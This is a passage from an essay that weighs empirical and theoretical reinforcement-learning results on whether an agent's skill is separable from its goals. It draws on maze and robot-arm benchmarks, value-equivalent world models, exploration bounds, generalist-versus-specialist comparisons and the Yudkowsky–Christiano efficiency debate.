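The second average uses a hypothetical agent that acts in each state like one of the policies that made the recordings, chosen according to how often each policy visited that state. The test goals are the places where this agent might end up. Every part of the route is therefore familiar, and only the combination is new. These should be about the easiest new goals for an agent with a general skill for pursuing goals.

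*OGBench* (2024), a set of test environments for agents of this type, allows a rough comparison. In its mazes, a simulated four-legged "ant" has to walk to five test goals. One set of recordings shows an ant walking through the maze to one random goal after another. Another has only walks of at most four maze cells, so the agent may have to join up to eight of them. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the six methods that OGBench compares. The hierarchical method, HIQL, has one policy that picks intermediate goals and another that walks to them. The contrastive method, CRL, learns which states tend to follow which within a recording.

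| Maze | HIQL, long walks | HIQL, short walks | CRL, long walks | CRL, short walks | Imitation, long walks | Imitation, short walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 96 | 94 | 95 | 53 | 29 | 45 |
| Large | 91 | 67 | 83 | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| Giant | 65 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best agents do well on standard goals when trained on long recordings, even in the large maze. When trained on short ones, HIQL still works in the medium maze but fails almost completely in the giant one, although the maze, the body and the test goals are the same for both kinds of recording. The comparison is imperfect because the imitator did better with short recordings than with long ones in the medium maze, so the recordings must differ in more than whether the agent needs to join them together.

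Training has to include a variety of situations as well as a variety of goals. In the most basic task for a simulated robot arm, picking up a cube and putting it down somewhere else, success fell from 99 to 6 per cent when the training recordings came from an expert whose movements contained no random noise. Without the noise, the recordings covered too few situations.

The agents can do some joining without being trained for it. The OGBench team found that policies usually learned best when all their training goals came from later in the same recording, even on tasks that require joining. They call this ability "magical" and would prefer a method whose success they could explain.

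Other goals lie outside the training range in a simpler sense. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which all training goals were in one quarter of a workspace and test goals could be anywhere in it. Performance dropped for both methods tested. The better one had a built-in rule that rotating the scene rotates the correct action. That rule extends a skill from one quarter to the other three, but the agent did not have to learn it.

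An agent can also have a low success rate even though its skill is intact. In an unfamiliar environment, it may competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of agents from more than 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, aimed at predicting from an agent's training what it will pursue there. Such an agent still fails to serve the goal it was given, which is the critic's concern, but the survival of its skill matters a great deal to the question of whether skill is separable from goals.

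### Two attempts to close the gap

In the 2025 study, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by changing how an imitator represents places. If the bedroom robot's internal description of the hall resembles its description of the kitchen, then asking it to go to the hall will send it towards the kitchen, and it knows the way from there to the hall. Their method trains the description of the present state to predict the description of a state a random number of steps later, so places on a common route come to have similar descriptions.

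They tested this on eight OGBench tasks, mostly mazes with walks of at most four cells. Average success rose from 26 per cent for plain imitation to 35 per cent. The average rose from 21 to 33 per cent on tasks where the agent received its position and joint angles directly, and from 34 to 37 per cent where it saw only images. Success rose from 3 to 19 per cent for the simulated ant in the large maze, and from 29 to 51 per cent for the simulated humanoid in the medium maze.

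Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues also placed intermediate goals along the route to each test goal to see how success changes with distance. Every method's success rate fell once the goal was more than four cells away, the length of the longest training walks. Their own method's rate fell most slowly, but no method reached the distant goals in the giant maze, and the researchers acknowledge that a gap remains.

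In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) left the imitator much as it was and gave it more goals. They first trained a model to generate examples of states that might follow a given state and action, in the near or distant future. The model learns partly from its own forecasts. Its forecast from the kitchen includes the hall, and its forecast from the bedroom includes the kitchen and whatever it forecasts from there, so the bedroom forecast eventually includes the hall. The program then pairs the bedroom with the hall as an imagined goal, which is the training example that the recordings lacked. Half of the imitator's training goals were imagined, and the rest came from the recordings.

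| Tasks | Imitation alone | With imagined goals |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving through mazes, average | 31 | 79 |
| Point in the giant maze | 0 | 54 |
| Ant seeing only images, average | 29 | 56 |
| Robot arm with cubes and buttons, average | 13 | 52 |

The researchers made new recordings for the point mazes because the point sat idle after reaching its goal in many of the old ones. The image result is less impressive than it looks. Its starting figure of 29 per cent comes from an imitator that worked from compressed images, while a standard imitator scored 45 per cent and HIQL scored 69 per cent.

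The robot arm tests measure the gap most directly. Each new recording showed a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, but the test goals needed several. The same imitator averaged 44 per cent when it learned from the original, longer recordings and 13 per cent with the short ones. Adding imagined goals raised the average to 52 per cent, so on these three tasks they more than made up for the missing long recordings.

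In a control experiment in the point mazes, the model generated only goals that could follow within a single recording, and the average reached just 37 per cent. The extra training examples helped much more when they crossed from one recording to another. A defender of the thesis can say that the recordings already contained the information the agent needed, and that a general procedure extracted it without any reference to what the goals were. The critic can answer that the agent pursued the new goals only after they had become training goals, which fits the reply.

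### One agent's limits and possible agents

Defenders of the strong thesis can answer that it is a design-time claim about possible agents, so one agent's limits do not refute it. Ollivier's result about codes challenges only run-time orthogonality, in which one agent serves every goal, and applies only to agents with finite codes. The robot that neglected the parcel had no room in its code for the hall. A robot whose code recorded both the hall and the kitchen would have served both requests perfectly, as would two specialist robots, one for each request.

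The example also suggests that nothing about parcels caused the trouble, because the robot began to neglect the pan instead when the owner's habits changed. Efficiency loss predicts a handicap that stays with the same goals, but this one moves to a different goal when the training frequencies change.

Which goals real agents fail to reach also varies with their design. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives results for 13 methods on each of five goals in a large point maze. IVL reached the third goal every time but never reached the second. QRL never reached the third, and CRL reached the second 42 per cent of the time. If all 13 methods had failed to reach one goal but easily reached others at the same distance, a defender would have had to explain why.

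Defenders can add that better training keeps widening the range. In 2024, the best of the six methods in OGBench rearranged three cubes successfully 4 per cent of the time. Two years later, the imitator with imagined goals succeeded 31 per cent of the time after learning from recordings of single moves, although it received a simpler description of the goal. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that designers can broaden the tasks an agent trains on by lengthening its code. In *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) let the later parts of the code depend on the earlier ones, so that a rough description of the task determines which details to record next. This improved performance moderately, with the largest gains on tasks that needed precise positions or went beyond the behaviour in the training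 data.

I would expect the boundary to keep moving, as it has so far — but this pattern is weaker support than it seems.

The critic can reply that each improvement brings new goals inside the training range, and that the agents still do worse outside that range. Incompleteness predicts that agents of any design will be unable to pursue certain classes of goal, and no experiment described here has found such a class. But people who believe in incompleteness would not expect the missing classes to include goals like reaching a particular cell in a maze.

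### What the answer costs the original argument

Even if an agent's failures don't count against the thesis because some other agent might succeed, its successes clearly still support the thesis in one respect. Each goal on which a many-goal agent succeeds confirms one small instance of the weak thesis, even if the agent fails on other goals.

But the argument from many goals needs more than a list of instances. Success on the tested goals is supposed to be a reason to expect success on the rest, and evidence of that kind must satisfy the law of likelihood. The table extends the earlier example of the robot and the spoon, again with invented figures.

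| Assumption about the test | Chance of success if the thesis is true | Chance of success if the rival is true | Odds after a success | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good test of the thesis | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 for | 7 to 1 against |
| Most designs would fail anyway | 40% | 30% | 4 to 3 for | 7 to 6 against |
| Only the thesis makes success at all likely | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 for | 11 to 10 against |

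The first row repeats the earlier figures. On those figures, a defender who claims three-to-one support from a success must accept seven-to-one odds against the thesis after a failure. Defenders answer that the robot may fail because of its code or its recordings even if the thesis is true, which amounts to moving to the second row. In that row, either result gives almost no evidence about the thesis.

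The third row is the only one where a success counts for a lot and a failure for little. The test goal there has to be one that an agent would almost never reach if the rival view were true. Goals from the training distribution don't qualify, because every view in the dispute predicts success on them. Goals that join two recordings are better, since they test whether an agent can apply its skill to something new. The partial successes on these goals are evidence against the idea that the agent stores a separate routine for each goal. They are only weak evidence for rejecting incompleteness or efficiency loss, because both views are compatible with a walking robot being able to walk to a different cell.

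The disputed goals, such as counting grains of sand and helping people, differ in kind. A more informative experiment would train an agent on one kind of goal, such as fetching things, and test it on another that is equally hard, such as keeping people out of the kitchen. If skill were tied to the goals an agent was trained on, it would be surprising for the agent to succeed at the new kind without further training.

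## The reply that competence is shaped by the goals pursued in learning

Suppose the household robot spends a year fetching cups. It crosses the kitchen thousands of times but never opens the bedroom wardrobe, so it learns nothing about how the wardrobe doors move. It also passes a lamp on every errand. If it wrongly expects the lamp to be on, it still delivers the cup and earns its reward, so training doesn't correct the mistake. The robot's goal shapes what it learns by determining where it goes and which mistakes reduce its reward.

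This gives critics of the strong thesis a deeper objection than the one about the range of training goals. After its year of fetching cups, the robot knows the flat differently than it would if it had fetched socks. If all competence is like this, an agent's skill always depends on the goals it pursued while learning, even if there were many. Relabelling lets the robot learn more from each trip, but the robot still learns only from trips it has made.

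### Models that are good enough for a purpose

A planner rarely needs everything that a world model could contain. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly what it does need. Planning repeats one calculation, which turns an estimate of how good the next state is into an estimate for the present one:

new value of s = E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

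Here the policy π chooses the action a, the model predicts the next state s′, and the function v assigns a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if this calculation gives the same result with both models for every state, every policy in Π and every function in V. A learned model that is value equivalent to the real world is good enough for planning with those policies and functions, even if it is wrong about everything else.

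The true model always passes this test. Adding a policy or a function never lets in a model that failed before, and it may rule out some that passed. Grimm and colleagues prove a limit on how many numbers in the model remain free:

free numbers ≤ |S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

|S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The planner uses m policies and k functions, none of which is a weighted combination of the others. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 1,900 numbers that can vary freely. With five policies and ten functions, at most 1,000 of them remain free. With five policies and 20 functions none do, and only the true model is acceptable. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues that competence at a sufficiently varied set of goals requires an accurate model.

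Designers may have good reason to use a model that is far less complete than the true one. Grimm and colleagues show that when a model's capacity is limited, training it to predict everything as accurately as possible can make it fail the test, even though another model of the same size would pass. The model may use capacity to predict the wardrobe that it needs for predicting the cup.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) applies a looser test to agents with a single reward. A model passes if it gives the correct total reward for every policy in a set Π. In general, many models pass even when Π contains every possible policy, and planning with any model that passes in that case gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. These models can differ in any way that doesn't affect the reward.

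### A door and a lamp

A small example shows what such a model can leave out. A robot can press a green button, which opens a door and switches a lamp on, or a red button, which opens the door and switches the lamp off. It can also wait, which changes nothing, and nobody ever shuts the door. During training the robot earns 1 for every step that ends with the door open. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 2.

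The robot's learned model is right about the door but predicts that the lamp never changes. The table compares the model's predictions with what actually happens when the door starts shut and the lamp starts off. The robot takes one action and then waits forever.

| First action | Door reward, true | Door reward, forecast | Lamp reward, true | Lamp reward, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
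| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts for the door are perfect under every policy that takes only the door into account. Now the owner asks for light, and the reward becomes 1 for every step that ends with the lamp on. All three forecasts are 0, so the robot chooses at random. If it does so at every step, the lamp is on about half the time. Another model might reverse the two buttons' effects on the lamp. It would pass every test involving the door, but a robot that used it would press red whenever it was asked for light, and the lamp would stay off.

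Getting light is no harder than opening the door, since each takes one press. If the robot had trained to get light, its model could have been just as wrong about the door. A few requests for light during training would have ruled out both faulty models.

Training on more goals doesn't always help, though. Suppose the green button works only half the time, and when it works it both opens the door and turns on the lamp. A model that treats the door and the lamp as separate coin tosses correctly gives each a 50 per cent chance. It therefore also predicts the correct average reward for any weighted sum of the two, such as 1 for the door plus 2 for the lamp. But it puts the chance of getting both on the first press at 25 per cent instead of 50. Training on a hundred different weighted sums would not correct this error, but training on a single goal that required the door to be open *and* the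 lamp to be on would.

### MuZero's model and unfamiliar actions

DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, learns an economical model of this kind. The model is trained to predict rewards, values and the program's own choices, but not what the board or screen will look like. Grimm and colleagues (2021) argue that this training approximately pursues proper value equivalence.

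In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts reward. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. Starting from states that the agents normally reached, they compared the model's predicted reward with the actual reward for every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, or four in the others. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made very inaccurate predictions for the policies that the same agents adopted later.

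These errors limited what the agents could work out by planning. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions that a learned policy suggests. He and colleagues removed these suggestions, so the search treated all actions alike, and made it estimate outcomes by simulating random actions in its model. In the pole task, this search worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with the true rules. In the other two tasks, it failed completely.

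The reward never changed in these experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about new goals. A new goal usually requires actions that the old one did not, and MuZero's model was least reliable about such actions even with the reward it had learned to predict. However, MuZero is an extreme case because its model is trained to predict so little else, and He and colleagues warn that their conclusions don't apply directly to other methods.

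### Familiar parts in new combinations

A more recent test does change the goal, and most of its models learn to predict much more than reward. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, start from a weakness in recordings of experts. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, a model can ignore the action altogether and still predict every recording perfectly:

T̂(s, a) = T(s, π<sub>E</sub>(s))

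T is what really happens, T̂ is the model's prediction and π<sub>E</sub> is the expert's policy. For example, if every recording of the household robot in the hall shows it walking towards the kitchen, a model can predict that the robot will get nearer the kitchen whatever it does. The error appears only when a planner uses the model to predict what would happen if the robot turned back.

Nam and colleagues took four standard tasks and designed eight new ones that use the same bodies, objects and physics. In the standard Push-T task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Two of the new tasks are Avoid-T, in which the agent must go to a corner without touching the block, and Push-T Antigoal, in which it must push the block away from the target. They confirmed statistically that the positions, angles and actions in the new tasks were each common enough in the original recordings,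 and only the combinations were unusual. For example, the recordings included agents far from the block and movements to the left, but they rarely showed a distant agent moving away from the block.

Five models learned from images. Three others received the true positions and angles, so errors in interpreting images could not cause them to fail. A planner used each model to reach a situation 25 steps ahead in a recording of the task. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the image models, LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model, and for a true-state model with the same type of predictor. The original tasks are in bold.

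| Task | Requires handling an object | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two rooms** | No | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| New route | No | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | Yes | 85 | 85 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | No | 27 | 85 | 100 |
| Stack-T | Yes | 46 | 32 | 71 |
| Push-T Antigoal | Yes | 57 | 51 | 81 |
| **Insert peg** | Yes | 27 | 70 | 74 |
| Avoid peg | No | 28 | 74 | 92 |
| Extract peg | Yes | 6 | 24 | 17 |
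| **Move cube** | Yes | 31 | 73 | 30 |
| Move around cube | No | 7 | 75 | 95 |
| Grip cube diagonally | Yes | 27 | 52 | 19 |

With the true state, the model did at least as well as before on every new task that involved only free movement, and worse on every new task that involved handling an object. Its average one-step prediction error was 1.2 times the original on Avoid-T but 476 times the original on Stack-T, although the original error was tiny. Nam and colleagues suggest a physical reason. In free space, a step to the left has much the same effect everywhere, so a model can combine what it has learned about places with what it has learned about steps. But the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the block, so a new combination may require knowledge missing from the recordings.

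They also tested for the shortcut directly by holding the state fixed, replacing the expert's action with alternatives, and measuring how much a model's prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the expert's goal had left little choice of action. One would expect this from a model that partly ignores the action, though a small change doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

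All this supports the critic's claim that a goal can affect an agent's model of the world. The size of the effect is unclear because Nam and colleagues did not train any models on the new tasks for comparison. Moving around a cube may be easier than moving it, which would explain a rise from 30 to 95 per cent, and extracting a peg may be harder than inserting one. The strong thesis concerns goals of equal difficulty, and without that comparison we cannot tell how much of each drop comes from ignorance rather than from harder tasks.

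LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model learned from the same recordings, but on Avoid-T LeWorldModel succeeded 27 per cent of the time and Sensorimotor World Model 85 per cent. Sensorimotor World Model is also trained to infer which action came between two successive states, which it couldn't do if it ignored actions. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but how much competence survives a change of goal seems to depend partly on the training method. The extra training didn't help on Stack-T, where Sensorimotor World Model did worse than LeWorldModel.

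### Skills learned on the way to one goal

Working towards one goal can also teach an agent things that are useful for other goals. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm a single difficult goal to pursue on every attempt, such as putting a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. It received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. An arm that moved at random never achieved any of the three goals tested, in 600,000 attempts at each. The learning arm first put the lid on the box after about 3,200 attempts on average, and first inserted the peg after about 15,900.

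By then the arm had learned to move its hand, push objects and pick them up. It later succeeded at the difficult goal more often than an arm that had practised goals ranging from easy to hard. When Liu and colleagues tested it on those easier goals, it could still reach some that lay on the way to the difficult one, most clearly in the box and peg tasks. In another experiment, the arm first learned to put a block in a box. An agent that started with what this arm had learned then mastered moving a block between two bins somewhat faster than one that started from nothing, though Liu and colleagues describe the difference as "not drastic".

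The title overstates how far the arm relied on a single goal. The arm pursued one goal when it acted, but Liu and colleagues then trained it to reach many of the states it had passed through, much as in relabelling. When they trained the policy only on the difficult goal, it performed worse. The arm's general skills therefore came from learning about many goals, even though it collected all its experience while pursuing one.

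That one goal still affected how much the arm experienced. The arm kept moving the objects to new positions until it could achieve the goal reliably, and then it explored less. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze an unreachable goal, it headed for the goal, got stuck and left a fair number of places unvisited. Agents seem to learn more from pursuing some goals than others, at least when they have no other reason to explore. The goals in the transfer tests were also closely related to the original. Nobody tested whether an arm that had learned to insert a peg could stop another arm from inserting one.

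### Values as filters

Francis Heylighen makes the broadest version of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, drawing on biology. An animal that ate every berry to find out which ones were poisonous would soon die. A bitter taste makes it spit out a poisonous berry before swallowing it. Donald Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting a harmful option before it kills the animal. Heylighen argues that perception works the same way. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the neutral background, so an organism never has a neutral picture of the world that it could then add values to.

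Heylighen argues that any intelligence in the real world has to work like this. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, too many for any computer to examine. The real world has far more possibilities. A mind that first built a complete, value-free model and then evaluated every consequence of every action would never finish. This is a version of the frame problem, AI's old difficulty with deciding what is relevant. Organisms avoid it because many partly independent values direct their attention. Heylighen concludes that an agent judging everything by the number of paperclips would lose those filters and be too overwhelmed to be dangerous.

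The argument gives good reason to think that a capable agent needs filters, and MuZero's poor performance without its learned suggestions supports this. But what is relevant depends on the goal. A paperclip maker needs filters that pick out steel, wire and factories, and the argument doesn't show that it could not acquire them. In chess, Heylighen's own example, MuZero's learned policy directs it to a few promising moves, so it doesn't examine 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. MuZero acquired that filter by pursuing checkmate, which has no biological value to a computer program.

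Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with a short list of legal moves. In an open world, competing values also check one another, and an agent with one overriding goal would lack that protection. This is a reasonable worry about building such agents, but an agent can have many working preferences that serve a single final goal. For example, an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips may dislike rust because rust ruins them. It is an open question whether one final goal could govern so many preferences without making the agent rigid. Biology offers little evidence because every living organism descends from ancestors that survived and reproduced, which leaves no comparison group of minds that evolved under some other goal.

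### Learning history and final goal

The evidence so far shows that what an agent can do depends on what it pursued while learning. But the strong thesis is about the goal an agent has once it is capable, which can differ from the one it had while learning. For example, a doctor who studied anatomy to please a parent still knows anatomy after that motive has gone.

The table uses invented success rates to show what each kind of dependence would look like for two equally difficult goals.

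| What the robot pursued while learning | Success if its final goal is cups | Success if its final goal is socks |
|---|---|---|
| Cups only | 95% | 40% |
| Socks only | 40% | 95% |
| Everything in the flat | 93% | 93% |

In these figures, performance depends heavily on learning history and not at all on the final goal, which would be compatible with the strong thesis. The figures would count against the thesis if robots that had practised on socks still scored 75 per cent on them and no other design did better. *AnyGoal* corresponds only to the top row, because its models learned from one set of goals and were then tested on others. The study has no counterpart to the second row, in which models would learn from recordings of peg extraction and then have to insert pegs.

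Designers can give an agent the broad history of the bottom row by setting it varied goals or by having it explore without any task. *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that the data behind many robot world models can be biased towards narrow behaviours, and describes a system that collects large amounts of exploratory data from real robots to cover more states and actions. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 objectives that come from the agent itself, including various kinds of curiosity. Curiosity gave the strongest overall results when the model also had to reconstruct what the agent observed, which requires it to represent the lamp whether or not anyone wants light.

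Curiosity is itself something an agent pursues, so it too affects what the agent learns. Keller and colleagues found that the best combination of methods varied between experiments, which suggests that no way of exploring is ideal for every later use. But designers can choose how an agent explores without knowing what its final goal will be. An agent that already has a final goal can also explore to help achieve it. For example, a robot that cares only about cups has a reason to look inside the wardrobe once, in case it contains cups.

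### Where the final goal could still matter

Some goals might forbid the experience that an agent needs. A robot whose final goal is that nothing in the flat should ever move can't push a door to see how it swings, so it may not know how to stop a draught from slamming the door. Someone paid to keep the flat undisturbed would face the same restriction, so by Yudkowsky's standard the handicap is part of the difficulty of keeping things still, rather than a result of having that as a final goal. Either of them could also have learned about doors earlier and somewhere else.

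The robot's designers therefore have to give it the final goal after it has learned, without damaging what it knows. This is simple in principle if the world model is separate and the reward function can be replaced, but much harder if the same training produces both the agent's skills and its goals. MuZero's model would be a bad starting point for an agent with a different goal, since it contains little that does not serve the original reward. This one unsuitable design suggests that the strong thesis is a poor guide to what ordinary training will produce, though it does not refute the thesis.

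The critic's point is more damaging to the argument from many goals. If the goals an agent succeeds at also determined what it learned, we can infer success at a new goal only to the extent that it requires what the old goals required. These requirements seem to overlap a lot for moving through empty space, but they often overlapped too little for handling objects, even when the new task involved the same block and table.

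Broad knowledge also requires more memory and experience, and Millidge's essay argues that the difference is large. For example, a model that covers both the door and the lamp requires more of each than one that covers only the door. But an agent that wants only light can also use a small model that leaves out the door. The extra memory and experience are needed to be ready for both goals, so an agent with a single strange goal can do without them.

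## What serving many goals costs in performance

An agent that can pursue many goals needs extra memory and experience. This is a problem for the strong thesis only if particular goals account for some of the extra, rather than it all coming from serving many goals at once. It therefore matters both how much extra the agent needs and why it needs it.

### Planning and habit

In "Orthogonality is expensive", Millidge argues that the planner with separable parts needs a lot of computation to be flexible, because it has to plan afresh at every step. If the household robot has five possible actions and looks ten steps ahead, it has 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, sequences to choose from before each move. A robot with a learned habit, such as turning left in the hall when fetching a cup, gets its next action from a single pass through its network.

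Engineers therefore usually train agents to store the results of planning in a policy or value function. This takes much less computation, but it ties the agent to one reward. An agent can reduce computation further by having no separate world model and learning only what affects its reward, as the original deep Q-learning agents did. Nobody can later recover the information it ignored. A fully flexible agent has to keep that information in case it matters for a future goal, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for its present goal.

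Millidge concludes that full flexibility is neither typical nor ideal. People and trained networks lie somewhere between a fully flexible planner and an agent that acts only on habit. How sharply performance falls as flexibility increases could determine whether the future contains a few very general AI systems or many specialised ones.

Millidge accepted the objection that the orthogonality thesis concerns design time, and suggested calling the run-time property "well factoredness" instead. The objection seems right, because an agent that wants only paperclips can have only habits that serve that goal, and Millidge gives no reason why those habits would take more computation than habits that serve a nobler one. The essay is more of a problem for the argument from many goals than for the thesis, because the agents whose skill is most clearly separable from their goals also take the most computation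 to run.

Some of that computation may be avoidable. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on ten families of simulated tasks. Newt plans with a world model. MR.Q also learns to predict what will happen next, but it uses prediction only to improve its internal description of the situation, and it acts without planning. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in every family with less computation, and it adapted better to tasks it had not practised. So an agent can learn knowledge that is useful for many tasks without searching at every step. It is less clear how much prediction contributed, because a simpler agent that learned no predictions also matched or beat Newt in the four families where it was tested.

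### The price of being ready for anything

Theorists have calculated part of the price of flexibility. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that first explores a world without any reward. It then receives a reward function and has to find a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data. For a world with S states and A actions, with the length of each episode and the required accuracy held fixed, the number of episodes it needs grows roughly as follows:

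one reward, known in advance: S × A

any reward, revealed afterwards: S² × A

Jin and colleagues prove that no method of exploring can avoid the extra factor of S. In a world with 1,000 states, preparing for every possible reward takes on the order of a thousand times as much experience as preparing for one. Value equivalence suggests that this is because a robot with one known goal mainly needs to learn how good each action's result is on average, which is a single number. To be ready for any goal, it needs to learn the probability of each of the S possible results.

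An agent needs much less data if it has to be ready only for a fixed list of goals. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent needs about as much data as it would for one known reward, apart from logarithmic factors. The list can be long, provided that its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and that the goals are chosen without looking at the data. A household robot that must be ready for ten thousand ordinary errands meets these conditions. The agent needs the extra factor of S in data when it must be ready for rewards that an adversary might invent.

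Both results apply only to worlds small enough to list state by state, and they bound the number of episodes, not computing time. Within those limits they slightly support the strong thesis, because the S × A guarantee is the same whichever single reward the designers choose. An agent may need less experience for some goals, but it never needs more than the guarantee specifies.

With enough memory and data, a generalist need not perform worse than a specialist. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a theorem that if a text-predicting generalist makes no avoidable errors on an even mixture of tasks, it makes none on any single task, so it matches every specialist. Avoidable error can't be negative, so it averages zero only if it is zero on every task. A specialist may discard distinctions that only other tasks require.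 The theorem assumes a flawless generalist. Any performance loss in a real one must come from limits on its memory, data or training, and these limits could still be severe.

### How much inefficiency would matter

In the exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky's standard is 95 per cent efficiency, while Christiano's approaches 100 per cent. The two standards differ most when the loss of efficiency does not shrink as the agent grows. Christiano suggests that some useful algorithms may naturally optimise an agent's own sense data, and that redirecting them towards the outside world may take a constant fraction of the agent's resources. If that fraction were 3 per cent, the thesis would meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Christiano's, however large the agent became. Christiano also considers a way round the problem, discussed earlier, that a goal may inform decisions only down to a certain level of detail.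 Designers could describe a complicated goal indirectly, as "whatever is written in the envelope over there". But even this description may be longer than the simplest goal, so a small disadvantage could remain.

Yudkowsky's standard is lenient because, he suggests, an AI with human values and 95 per cent efficiency would be at no disadvantage in colonising other galaxies, and at little disadvantage even if AI developed slowly. Christiano agrees that a 5 per cent handicap would be "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". In his toy model, two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction, so a project with a 5 per cent handicap still has about a 48 per cent chance of winning. The table applies the same model to larger handicaps and to more evenly matched projects.

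| Handicap | Chance of winning if productivity typically varies by a factor of 2 | Chance of winning if it typically varies by 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 35% |
| 20% | 41% | 5% |
| 50% | 24% | Almost none |

A handicap matters much more in a close race. Christiano notes that it also matters more with many competitors, or if the race lasts long enough for luck to even out. Taking his other views into account, he estimates the overall loss from a 5 per cent handicap at perhaps tenths of a per cent.

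He still prefers the stricter standard, because people can easily convince themselves that one approach is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent. He also doesn't share Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in the thesis. Even if 50 per cent efficiency were enough, he would only call the thesis "very likely", and he thinks human values are more likely to be an exception than paperclips.

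### One agent against many specialists

In related experiments, researchers have compared one many-goal agent with specialists that each train on a single task. It is not obvious how much practice the generalist should get for the comparison to be fair. Suppose each of 20 specialists practises its own task a million times. If the generalist also practises each task a million times, it gets 20 times as much experience as any one specialist. If it gets a million attempts in total, it can practise each task only 50,000 times. Researchers usually choose the first arrangement, which favours the generalist if practice at one task helps with another.

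Even so, specialists sometimes perform much better than generalists. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) describes a robot hand that learned to handle ten objects, including a can and a sugar box. Ten specialists received 1,000 rounds of training each, and one generalist received 10,000 rounds on all ten objects, with the same kinds of observation and reward. The specialists succeeded 94 per cent of the time on average, and the generalist 56 per cent. Another generalist, trained on recordings of the specialists' successes, reached 68 per cent. This second generalist was at a disadvantage because it had only the senses a real robot would have, while the specialists received privileged information about the state of the simulation.

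Other studies find a smaller gap. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) further trained a pretrained robot policy on 1 to 144 tasks that involved picking up household objects in simulated rooms. Policies trained on one task did slightly better at that task than policies trained on many. But with the same amount of data, 16 separate runs needed 2.9 times as many training steps as one run on 16 tasks to achieve a similar improvement.

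*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) provides the most careful comparison. The team trained one policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then compared it with specialists in trials where the evaluators did not know which policy they were watching. On tasks it had trained on, the generalist did about as well as the specialists in simulation but worse in ordinary tests with real robots. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data that may have lowered the generalist's performance.

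In other experiments, the generalist matches specialists with less training or outscores them. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, tested their method on 283 simulated tasks. On a set of 20 tasks for a humanoid robot, one agent matched the best specialists with half as much experience per task and one-fortieth as many parameter updates. It saved less computation than the number of updates suggests, because the method used batches four times as large when training on many tasks. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that a single agent achieved a higher mean score on 26 Atari games than 26 specialists, although very high scores on a few games can raise a mean.

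These results differ partly because some training methods handle interference between tasks better than others. An update that improves the robot's performance with cups may make it worse with socks. If a cup earns 100 points and a sock earns 1, errors about cups also affect the parameters far more, and the robot may neglect socks. Swapping the points would shift this handicap to cups, so it doesn't belong to either goal. When Nauman and colleagues simply applied a standard method to many tasks at once, performance fell. Their own method rescaled the rewards and used a training objective that is less sensitive to reward size. Conflicts between updates also became rarer as networks grew. Specialists stopped improving at around 64 million parameters, while the generalist was still improving beyond 250 million.

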